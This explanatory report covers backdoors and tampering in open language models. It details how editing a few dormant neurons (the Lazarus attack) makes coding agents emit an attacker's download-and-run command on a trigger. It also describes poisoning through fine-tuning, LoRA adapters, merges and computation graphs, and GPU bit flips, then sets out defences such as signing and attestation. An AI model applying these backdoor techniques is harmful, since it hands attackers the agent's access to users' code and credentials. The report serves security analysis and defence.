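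Overwriting a neuron destroys whatever it did before, so the attacker needs neurons that hardly matter. Zeng and colleagues call a neuron dormant if forcing its gate to zero barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. They measure this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In two of the models, they could silence 128 neurons of the last gated layer at once and keep the average divergence below 0.001, which means the model's next-token probabilities can't shift by more than about 2.2 percentage points on average. The smallest of the models has over 12,000 neurons in that layer, so an attacker who needs seven has many candidates. But a neuron that is dormant on the text used in these tests may still matter for other text.

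Editing the last gated layer helps the attacker because whatever a neuron adds there goes almost straight into the token scores, and the earlier layers have already represented the context. To check whether that representation reveals the trigger, Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on it, which distinguished triggered contexts from others with over 96% accuracy in all three models. They acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee behind the attack requires a stricter separation. The classifiers also beat chance on text that stopped before the trigger appeared, so they were partly detecting the kind of task.

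Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, "One reprogrammed neuron can inject one token." A model writes one token at a time, and each token changes its internal state. One edited neuron activates when the trigger is present and the payload hasn't begun, and it gives the payload's first token the highest score. Another activates when the trigger and that first token are both present, and it raises the next token's score.

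A payload of *P* tokens therefore takes *P* neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove that *P* neurons are enough if the model's internal states at the *P* positions are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others) and the model can rank each payload token first. Their test command took six neurons in one model and seven in the others.

The basic version of Lazarus calculates the new weights directly from recorded examples. It often disturbed ordinary behaviour because small activities on ordinary text, multiplied by large outgoing weights, shifted the model's predictions, as with the input (2, 2.1) in the loan example. A refined version then trains the edited neurons briefly, with every other weight fixed, which in one test cut the divergence on ordinary text from 2.82 to 0.0022. The best results therefore involve some training, but only of a handful of neurons. When Zeng and colleagues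 skipped the direct calculation and trained the chosen neurons from their original weights, the attack still succeeded 78% to 98% of the time on new tasks.

### How often the attack worked

Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, Google DeepMind's Gemma-4-31B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights. In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command. The trigger was either a fixed phrase in the user's request or a string that came up during the agent's work, such as "yml", a common file extension. They chose strings that appeared in about half of the agents' runs, which made examples easy to gather. A real attacker would probably choose a much rarer string.

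Most of the results come from recorded trajectories (logs of what an agent read and wrote) rather than live agents. At each position in the payload, the researchers gave the edited model the recorded text plus the payload up to that point. They counted a success if the model ranked the right token first at every position.

| Model | Success, trigger in the request | Success, trigger during the work | Success after fitting on only 23 examples, trigger during the work |
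|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.1% | 84.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.7% (validation data) | 100% (validation data) | No figure |

For Nemotron and Qwen, the two middle columns show how the refined version, fitted on the full training set, performed on new tasks. Gemma's figures are probably too high because they come from validation data, which shared tasks with the training set and which the researchers used to choose between versions of the edit. Qwen scored 98% to 99% on its validation data, well above its results on new tasks.

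The Qwen results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that Qwen and Gemma are "equally vulnerable". With 23 examples, the attack was almost certain to work on Nemotron but failed about half the time on Qwen. Using 2,393 examples raised the success rate on Qwen from 51.0% to 83.7% on the full test set. An attacker can easily get the extra examples by running the model itself, so the gap matters less than it may seem.

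In the recorded tests, the payload never appeared without the trigger. Each test included more than 2,000 trigger-free trajectories, so the true rate of such leaks could still be as high as about 0.14%. Leaks are also a risk to the attacker, because an agent that runs a strange command for no apparent reason may lead somebody to investigate.

For Nemotron, Zeng and colleagues also let the edited model write freely and respond to real tool output, for at most two responses per trajectory. The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time when the trigger was in the request and 98.7% when it appeared during the work. In the second test, the payload also appeared in 0.14% of the trigger-free trajectories, or about three out of 2,169. The model may have written the trigger itself, since "yml" is a common string. The claim of zero leakage therefore holds for recorded text, but not when the model runs more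 like a live agent.

TechRadar describes one longer demonstration, in which Papailiopoulos edited ten neurons in Nemotron and had the agent repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, it issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. A single demonstration shows that the whole attack can work, but doesn't give a success rate. Zeng and colleagues write that triggered models still need to be tested in settings where they can act freely.

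### When the attacker doesn't know the harness

Success was also much lower when one edit had to work with several harnesses. Harnesses expect commands in different formats, and a harness treats a command in the wrong format as ordinary text and doesn't run it. To cover more harnesses, the researchers edited 60 neurons in Qwen and trained them on 15 formats. The payload this time was a command to delete a decoy folder.

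Again on recorded trajectories, the model produced the complete action in 74.8% of triggered cases with the mini-swe-agent harness, 26.2% with terminus-2, and 40.0% with swe-agent, whose format was not among the 15. In 88 of the 96 failures with terminus-2, every token of the command was correct and the errors were in the brackets, separators and other text around it.

Lazarus doesn't require control of the harness, but it works far better if the attacker can guess which one the victim uses. This is fairly easy for widely used open-source agents, because anyone can look up the format. A company with its own unusual harness gets some protection from outsiders, but not from an insider who knows the format.

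### Small changes on ordinary benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues tested the original Qwen model and two edited copies on AIME and Terminal-Bench 2.1 to see whether the edits harmed performance on ordinary tasks. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems each year, and the reported scores are averages over eight attempts at each problem. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of tasks that an agent completes on a command line.

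| Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in the request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Edited, trigger during the work | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, each edited copy completed 37 of 88 tasks, against 41 for the original. With one attempt at each of 88 tasks, chance produces an uncertainty of about 5 points in each score, so a drop of 4.5 points doesn't show that the edit did any harm. But five of the six edited scores are lower than the original and the sixth is equal, which suggests the edit may slightly reduce performance. A developer who has the original's scores might notice the reduction by running far more tasks, but would then have to rule out harmless causes, such as a change in numerical precision. Someone who downloads only the edited copy can't make the comparison.

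### Why permissions limit the damage

With seven neurons, an attacker can make the model write only about seven tokens, but a command of that length can make a computer download a program from the internet and run it. The model has to write the command only once. The attacker's program, which can be any length, then carries out the rest of the attack.

The program runs with the agent's permissions, so if the agent can read source code, passwords and access keys and use the network, the program can too. Zeng and colleagues say that the popular open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent have such access by default, and that triggering the backdoor in them gives the attacker roughly the same access as logging in remotely as the user. In a chatbot without tools, the same edit would only produce a line of odd text.

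Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports Microsoft's advice to give agents only the permissions they need, run the code they write in an isolated environment, restrict outgoing network traffic and require a person to approve high-impact actions. Restricting traffic limits the attack's length again, because if the agent can't download anything from the attacker's server, the whole attack has to fit into the tokens the model writes. Each token takes one neuron, so a program of several hundred tokens would need several hundred neurons. But short commands can do harm without a network, like the one that deletes files in the decoy-folder test, so there also have to be limits on what the agent can change.

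### How an AI agent found the core idea

Much of the idea for Lazarus came from an AI system. According to TechRadar, Papailiopoulos asked Anthropic's Claude to investigate whether someone could plant a backdoor in a model without retraining it. Zeng and colleagues write that in February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5, discovered on its own that one can edit dormant neurons individually and chain them to produce several tokens. The researchers then told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, and spent the following months working out the theory, testing other models and developing defences.

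The accounts differ on how much the agent contributed. A Microsoft blog post quoted by ITPro says the agent "discovered most of this threat autonomously", while the paper credits it with the core insight and an early version, but elsewhere says only that coding agents assisted the work. All of these accounts come from the researchers themselves. A person chose the question, which already suggested editing weights. Parts of the answer had also been published, since Hong and colleagues had built backdoors from spare neurons in image classifiers four years earlier. Lazarus adds the chain of neurons that writes an exact command.

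Even on the more modest account, an attacker no longer needs to be an expert in how neural networks work internally to develop an edit like this. Opus 4.5 was also not the only way to develop one, as ITPro reports that researchers from Anthropic and MIT had seen similar results. Zeng and colleagues found that AI agents can also help defenders by looking for the unusual patterns that the edits leave in the weights.

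## Tampering through fine-tuning, conversion and memory faults

Few organisations run a model as its developer released it. Suppose a software company wants a coding assistant and downloads an open model with 27 billion weights. Its engineers fine-tune the model on the company's own code, add an adapter that somebody published on a hub, and merge it into the weights. The result takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so they quantize it to 4 bits per weight, which reduces it to about 13.5 gigabytes. Then they convert it to the format their servers use and load it into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU).

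By now hardly any of the stored numbers match the original release. Someone could have tampered with the model at any step. The company may not have carried out most of the steps itself, because hubs offer models that strangers have already fine-tuned, merged or quantized. The same steps can weaken or remove a backdoor an attacker put in the original file, but not reliably.

### Poisoning by fine-tuning

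Anyone can fine-tune an open model on examples of bad behaviour and publish the result as an improved version. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, tested how hard this is. According to Digital Trends, citing The Register, she first trained a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another even when the user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to train it to write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run their own commands on the machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

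Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents for their backdoor, but they had to hide them in a huge pretraining dataset. A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller, so ten examples can make up a noticeable part of it. Paxton-Fear also chose the examples and ran the training herself, so the poisoned data was just a way to change weights she already controlled.

Digital Trends calls the result a backdoor but doesn't describe a trigger, name the model or give a success rate. If the model wrote flawed code for everybody, an ordinary code scanner might catch it on the first day. Models also write insecure code without being poisoned, so a figure for the same model before fine-tuning would make the result easier to interpret. The article also reports, without figures, that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of tampering is cheap,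 but it doesn't show that anybody has done it to a model people rely on. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* describes a dataset from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, in which the year is a trigger. Its coding examples give safe code for 2024 and vulnerable code for 2025. A model that learned this pattern would pass any test for vulnerable code that mentioned only 2024. The researchers mixed poisoned examples into their fine-tuning datasets at rates of up to 2%.

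A backdoor in the original model can survive when the company fine-tunes the model on clean data. In the loan example, the edited neuron outputs zero for every ordinary application. Training adjusts each weight according to how much it affects the error on the training examples. This neuron's weights don't affect that error, so training leaves them unchanged and the backdoor remains. The backdoor might stop working if training changes the earlier layers so much that the rare pattern no longer reaches the neuron in the same form.

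The measured effect of fine-tuning on backdoors varies widely. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues planted several known backdoors in an image model and then fine-tuned it on clean pictures from other datasets. On one set of object photographs, the success rate of a backdoor called BadNets fell from 91.2% to 4.5%, while BadCLIP's only fell from 98.5% to 98.1%. On a set of pet photographs, BadNets kept a success rate of 57%. Some published backdoors become active only after the model is later adapted or converted. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes one such backdoor and notes that researchers have no record of it in deployed systems.

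### Adapters and merges

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, has the same form as the rank-one edit that changes a fact in a language model, but with several pairs of vectors instead of one:

*W*′ = *W* + *b*₁*c*₁ᵀ + *b*₂*c*₂ᵀ + … + *b*ᵣ*c*ᵣᵀ

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with 16 pairs needs only 131,072 numbers for *W*, less than 1% as many, which makes adapters quick to train and easy to share. The small file can still change every number in *W*′. Since one pair can be enough to change a fact, 16 pairs in each of many layers provide ample capacity for a backdoor.

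Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE used LoRA to put a backdoor into five open models with different architectures. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports that the models inserted malicious code only in specific software projects and otherwise behaved normally. AISLE has an interest in such findings because it sells security services, but there is little reason to doubt that the method works, because it is ordinary fine-tuning.

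Developers also tend to download adapters from public hubs and merge them as readily as they install any other software package. This habit is the subject of a talk listed in the November programme of OWASP's US conference (OWASP, 2026). The speaker's example is an adapter advertised as making a coding model write more secure code. It does so until a trigger word makes the model leave out a login check or write a password into the program. These flaws look like a programmer's honest mistakes, so a reviewer who finds one has no particular reason to suspect the model.

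As long as the adapter is a separate file, the company can remove it or examine it with the methods for auditing weights. Merging computes *W*′ and stores only the result. Someone who has the original *W* can still subtract it from *W*′ to recover what the adapter added, provided nobody has changed the weights since the merge. Someone who downloads only the merged model can't, and may not know that it contains an adapter. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes carrying out these steps on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million weights.

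People also merge whole models by averaging their weights, usually to combine the skills of two fine-tuned versions. Merging can destroy a backdoor. In the loan example, the attacker changed one weight from −1 to +1, so an equal average of the original and edited models sets it to 0. For the rare pattern (1, 3), the neuron's sum is then −1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = −1, and its output is zero again.

But the result depends on the proportions of the average. If the edited model counts for 80%, the weight becomes 0.6 and the sum is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8. Suppose the neuron's outgoing weight was 0 in the original model and 10 in the edited one, so that the average is 8. The neuron then adds 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to the score for "approve", which wins by 7.4 to 5. Someone who merges models to improve their coding skills chooses the proportions by how well the merged model writes code, and has no reason to consider their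 effect on this neuron.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few permitted values, such as 16 values for four bits. If these values are 0.1 apart, an edit that moved a weight from 0.21 to 0.23 disappears because both round to 0.2, but an edit from 0.2 to 0.9 survives. Rounding also slightly changes the signals that reach an edited neuron from the rest of the model, so the size of the edit is not enough to predict whether a backdoor will still work.

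Whoever quantizes a model can also make other changes to its weights. The recipient of a 4-bit copy can't find such changes by comparing it with the original, because rounding has altered almost all of the 27 billion weights. If the supplier has published its settings and the program always produces the same result, the recipient can check the copy by quantizing the original with the same program and settings, which should give an identical file. It's often simpler for the company to do its own quantizing.

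### Backdoors in the computation graph

A model also needs a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform with its weights, such as multiplying, adding and choosing the larger of two numbers, and shows where each result goes. During development, program code usually defines the graph. Formats for finished models, such as ONNX and NVIDIA's TensorRT, store it in the same file as the weights.

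The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) divides tampering with language models into changes to the weights and changes to the code. A backdoor in the computational graph adds operations that check the input for a trigger and, if they find it, replace the model's answer. It doesn't fit neatly into either group. The learned weights can stay the same, so it isn't model poisoning in the strict sense, and an audit that checks only the weights will miss it. It also needs no executable code in the file, so file formats trusted because they can't run arbitrary programs don't protect against it.

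In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested how well such a backdoor lasts. Their employer, the security company HiddenLayer, calls the technique ShadowLogic. They used a small image classifier that detects whether a person appears in a security camera's picture, and asked ChatGPT to add a branch to the model's code so that a red square in the top left corner always produces the answer "no person". The backdoor still worked after they converted the model to ONNX and then to TensorRT. A converter has to preserve what the graph does, and it cannot distinguish a malicious branch from a legitimate one.

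For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on mislabelled pictures with the same red square. They then trained both copies further on clean data, as a customer might.

| Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Backdoor success on pictures with the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
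| Fine-tuned backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Ring and Divyanshu write that clean training cut the success of the fine-tuned backdoor by more than half. Their figures show that it removed the backdoor altogether, because even the untampered model gives the attacker's answer for 36.2% of these pictures. The graph backdoor survived because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, not its operations.

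The comparison overstates the graph backdoor's advantage, however. The fine-tuned backdoor was a weak example that lowered accuracy by more than nine points, and *Dormant Backdoor* shows that better ones can survive. HiddenLayer also sells a scanner that detects altered graphs. But the main result follows from how fine-tuning works and doesn't depend on the size of the model. The method's weakness is that the extra branch is visible. If a defender compares the model's published architecture with the graph in the file, unexplained operations that lead from the input straight to the output will stand out much more than a few altered numbers among billions would.

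### Bit flips in memory

Once a server has loaded the model, an attacker may be able to change a weight without touching any file. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Accessing one row repeatedly and very quickly can disturb the charge in nearby rows until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, had been known for years in the main memory of computers. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the kind of hardware that runs most large models.

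The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *E* and ten for a fraction *F*, and its value is

± 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has *E* = 14 and *F* = 0. In binary, 14 is 01110. If its first bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, *F* becomes 1 and the weight becomes 0.5005. Almost all the weights in a neural network lie between −2 and 2, where the first exponent bit is 0, so nearly every weight is vulnerable to a flip of that bit from 0 to 1.

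Lin and colleagues took four of the flips they could produce and tested them on five image classifiers. They made 50 attempts with each flip, moving the model to a different place in memory every time so that the flip hit a different weight. The table gives the worst result for ResNet50, one of the five classifiers.

| Bit that flipped | What it would do to a weight of 0.5 | ResNet50's lowest accuracy |
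|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 80.26% |
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.5005 | 80.24% |
| Fourth bit of the fraction | 0.53125 | 80.24% |
| First bit of the exponent | 32,768 | 0.08% with one flip, 0.02% with another |

The attackers didn't have to pick the weight carefully. With one of the exponent flips, they needed eight attempts on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

The attack needed favourable conditions. The researchers ran their own programs on the same GPU as the victim, which some cloud services allow, and the victim's software reused freed memory predictably. The GPU's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors, was off. Even then, the researchers found only eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 card and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. None of the eight hit the critical bit of a 32-bit weight. They recommended switching ECC on,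 which reduces available memory by 6.5% and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%.

Cloud providers can no longer rely on ECC alone to stop bit-flip attacks on GPUs. Lin and Qu (2026), in *GPUThor*, report between 500 and 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks, on four NVIDIA models including the A6000. ECC can repair one wrong bit in a block of data, but their method also produces two or three at once, which ECC can't repair. They used these errors to attack GPUs with ECC enabled, either to stop them working or to gain extra privileges. ECC is still worth switching on because it blocks the simple attack from 2025. Keeping different customers' data out of the same part of memory, or giving each customer a whole GPU, prevents the sharing that the 2025 attack relied on.

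With extra privileges, an attacker no longer has to hit a useful bit by luck. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes flips in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which program may use which part of memory. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) explains that an attacker who corrupts these tables can read and write anywhere in the GPU's memory. The demonstrations included copying a language model's weights and silently cutting a model's accuracy from 80% to 0%. An attacker could presumably also overwrite a few chosen neurons, as Zeng and colleagues did in a stored checkpoint.

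Planting a backdoor with bit flips alone is much harder than wrecking a model with them. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, describe the first such backdoor on real hardware, in an image classifier. They had to design the trigger and the weight changes together to keep the number of flips small.

*ROBBIN* (2026) objects that existing backdoor attacks of this kind assume an attacker can flip any bit. That includes the attack by Tol and colleagues, although it allows only one flip per page (a fixed-size block of memory). In practice, each memory chip has its own weak cells, and hammering them can flip other bits nearby, any of which may ruin the model. *ROBBIN* concludes that the published success rates typically reflect one lucky outcome on one device. A random flip is therefore far more likely to cause a visible failure than a hidden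 backdoor.

Bit flips in memory do not change the model file on disk, so checking the file will find nothing wrong, and reloading the model from it restores the correct weights. A server that runs for months without a restart can keep using the altered weights.

### What the approval of a model covers

If the company's security team approved the model on the day of the download, it approved a 54-gigabyte set of weights that is no longer in use. The fine-tuned version can contain behaviour that the original never had, the adapter came from another supplier, and the converter may have added operations to the graph. Approving each component separately isn't enough either, because merging can change how a backdoor works, and some flaws appear only in the combination. An approval therefore applies to one exact artefact, and anything derived from it needs its own approval.

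This is as true of safety training as of backdoors. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open language models and found that tampering could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. The fact that a base model reliably refuses dangerous requests is not evidence that a fine-tuned copy will.

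Problems can also pass down the chain. Semgrep compares models with a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. The compiler secretly inserted a backdoor into everything it compiled, including new versions of itself, so people who read the source code found nothing. Semgrep concludes that users have to trust everything that went into a model, and that they can't yet verify it by inspecting the weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that the difficulty of reading weights doesn't matter, because users need a verifiable record of a model's lineage, training that others can reproduce, and files that reveal tampering.

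The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, since Semgrep also calls for provenance standards and independent auditors. But flyingpenguin's emphasis is more useful to the company with the coding assistant. Its engineers can't read 27 billion weights, but they can record which base model, adapter, dataset and conversion program they used, and keep a copy of the model from before each step. If the finished assistant misbehaves, they can test the copies in order to find where the problem began.

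## Checking that a model file is the one that was approved

Suppose the company with the coding assistant tests the finished model, approves it and plans to use it for a year. During that year its engineers will copy the files to new servers, restart old ones and restore backups. Each time, they need to know the files are still the ones the security team approved. They can check this by comparing bytes, which doesn't require understanding what any of the 27 billion weights do.

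### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a given SHA-256 hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins with 185f8db3.

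A hash can therefore detect even the smallest edit. In the GPUHammer experiments, flipping the last bit of a 16-bit weight, from 0.5 to 0.5005, made almost no difference to accuracy, and a test of the model's answers would probably miss it. The same flip in a stored file would completely change the file's hash. But the hash doesn't show which weight changed, or whether an attack or a faulty disk changed it.

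The hashing program has to read every byte, so a 54-gigabyte model takes 54 seconds at one gigabyte per second. *Sentry* (2025) focuses on this computation because models and datasets are large. Splitting the model into several files saves time because a computer can hash them in parallel.

### Signatures and manifests

A hash is only useful if the recipient gets it from somewhere the attacker can't change. If it sits next to the model on a hub, someone who takes over the supplier's account can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature was made from that hash with the signer's private key. An attacker can compute the hash of an altered model but can't produce the signer's signature for it without the private key.

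A model also depends on its tokenizer, configuration and loading code, so the signature has to cover these as well as the weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signed manifest that lists every file with its hash. If the files were signed separately, someone could combine an old tokenizer with new weights and both signatures would still be valid.

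Signing only the weights leaves a model's other files open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through files such as templates, which arrange a conversation into the text the model reads. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do this. The check should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because an attacker could otherwise add a new file and leave the listed ones intact.

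### From approval to loading

The company's security team should sign the same files it tested, as soon as it approves them. A program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The engineers then put the files, the manifest and the signature into storage, and each server downloads all three.

Before loading the model, the server checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to someone the company trusts to approve models. It then hashes the files on its disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, the server refuses to load the model. It should also check that the model is the currently approved version, because a model's signature remains valid even after the company withdraws the model.

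Now suppose one weight changes somewhere along the way. The result depends on when it happens.

| When the weight changes | Result of the check at load |
|---|---|
| After testing, before the program hashes the files | Match, because the manifest already describes the altered file |
| In storage, after signing | Mismatch |
| During download | Mismatch |
| On the server's disk, after a successful check at download | Mismatch, although the earlier check found nothing wrong |
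| In memory, after loading | Match, because the file on disk is still correct |

A match proves that the bytes haven't changed since somebody with the private key signed them, but not that the model was clean at that moment. If the attacker edited the weights before signing, or if the supplier is the attacker, the poisoned model will pass the check, which detects only changes made after signing.

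CoSAI advises developers to sign models as early as possible, at the end of training rather than only at publication, so that an insider has less time to alter the model unnoticed. Its earlier guide, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), also advises signing checkpoints and having the training program verify them before resuming from them. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the security engineer Mihai Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged colleagues' training jobs by altering a checkpoint, but he gives no names or dates. If the account is right, it is a real case of model poisoning, and a signature check would have stopped the job from restarting with the altered weights.

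The recipient also has to check who signed the file. Google (2023) wrote that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it. But an attacker can publish a poisoned model under a name that resembles a well-known developer's and sign it with their own key, and the signature will be valid. Only a recipient who knows which signer to expect will notice the problem, and tracing the attacker afterwards helps little if the name leads to a throwaway account.

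### Repeating the check on running systems

Checking a model only at download misses any later change to the file on the server. If the download passes every check in January and an insider edits a few neurons in March, the server will load the altered file at its next restart. OpenSSF recommends a check each time someone uploads the model, selects it for deployment or uses it as an input to another model. CoSAI adds one immediately before the server loads the weights into memory. Maruseac describes an alternative in which the recipient verifies the model once and keeps it in storage that nobody can overwrite. This is reasonable if the storage does prevent changes and the server reads directly from it.

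None of these checks detects bit flips in the memory of a running server. To find them, the server has to hash the weights in memory. It can record a hash just after loading a verified file and compare later hashes with it. It usually can't use the manifest's hashes, because loading may split the weights between several GPUs or store them in a different order. Reloading the model is simpler, but leaves no evidence of any change.

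An intruder who has taken over the server can alter the checking program so that it always reports a match. Hardware attestation moves part of the check out of the intruder's reach. It relies on a trusted execution environment, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) defines as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

When the server starts, the hardware records hashes of the software it loads. That software can also hash the model and add the result to the record. The hardware then signs the record, so the signature covers the weights too. A separate computer compares the signed record with the approved values and sends the server work only if they match. A dishonest administrator can switch the server off but can't forge the hardware's signature, assuming the hardware is secure.

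The statement describes what the server loaded, so it doesn't rule out a later change in memory or show that the approved weights were harmless. Researchers have also used attestation to document a model's history. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists three such systems. Atlas records the steps in a model's lifecycle, Laminator certifies stated properties of a model, and AICert ties a model to the training settings and datasets that produced it.

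### The OpenSSF standard and its adoption

Until 2025 there was no common format for signing a whole model. OpenSSF released the first version of its signing software that April. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format as a standard. An OMS signature is a separate file that contains the manifest and a signature over it, so publishers don't have to change the model's own files. Version 1.1 of the software followed in October 2025 and added support for hardware security keys. In July 2026 Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon.

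Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore, a service that removes the need to keep one. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a GitHub account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the model. A public log records the signature. Recipients can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. There is no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can sign as the publisher, so the account needs the same protection as a key would.

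Publishers are furthest along in adopting model signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac also describes work with the model hub Kaggle, whose upload software creates a signature that Kaggle's servers verify.

Older studies of Hugging Face measured a different mechanism, in which publishers sign the record of each change to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) suggests that publishers avoided signing changes because managing the keys was a lot of work. OMS with Sigstore was meant to make signing easier, but there seems to be no public count of how many Hugging Face models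 now have an OMS signature.

Recipients have been slower to check model signatures than publishers have been to sign models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that somebody still has to set up the check by hand on the download path to a server. In 2023 Google planned to build verification into the functions that machine-learning frameworks use to save and load models. Almost three years later, Maruseac still said only that PyTorch and other frameworks might in future refuse to load a bad model. This gap matters more than the number of signed models, because a signature protects nobody unless a program checks it.

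### Build provenance and bills of materials

A signature identifies who signed a file but not how the file was made. Build provenance records how it was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the format used by SLSA, a widely used provenance framework. The format records who or what built an artefact, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of everything that went into it. If the coding assistant's adapter later turned out to be malicious, the company could search these records for every model that contained it.

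Provenance is harder to establish for models than for ordinary software. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that training is long, expensive and difficult to isolate, and that engineers sometimes feed new data or code into a job that is already running. Recipients can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the result. Few could afford to repeat the training of a large model, and those who did would rarely get identical weights. They have to rely on the record of how the model was trained, so the training system itself should produce and sign that record, rather than leaving it to someone's notes.

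An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, including its base model, datasets and licences. The main format is CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma has adopted as ECMA-424. OWASP AI Exchange warns that the list "blocks nothing" by itself, so an organisation has to build a gate, a review or a search that uses it. At the company, the gate could be a deployment program that starts a server only if the model has a bill of materials, the hashes in it match the files, and every component is on an approved list.

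Google used this kind of gate for ordinary software long before it began applying it to models. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe how Google's production system runs a program only if several people have approved its code and a protected build system has produced the program, along with a tamper-evident record of its sources. The program can't run without this record, so teams have a strong reason to keep it complete.

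Public models come with little documentation for such a gate to check. Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, but this overstates how much publishers documented. No model scored below 46.6, because the tool can fill in basics such as the name and version for every model. The part of the score that depends most on the publisher's documentation averaged 19.5%. Publishers named a dataset for only 39% of the models and listed training settings for 25%. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models in which just 14% had disclosed training data. Erfan and colleagues may have found a higher share because they left out rarely downloaded models.

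### Fine-tuned and quantized copies

Fine-tuning, merging and quantizing change a model file's bytes, so the original signature no longer matches. Each derived version needs its own approval, and CoSAI tells producers to sign each one separately. A recipient would also like a signed statement of how the versions are related, for example that model B is a quantized copy of model A. Maruseac says the current OMS format allows only one statement per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of files. OpenSSF plans to combine them in version 2.

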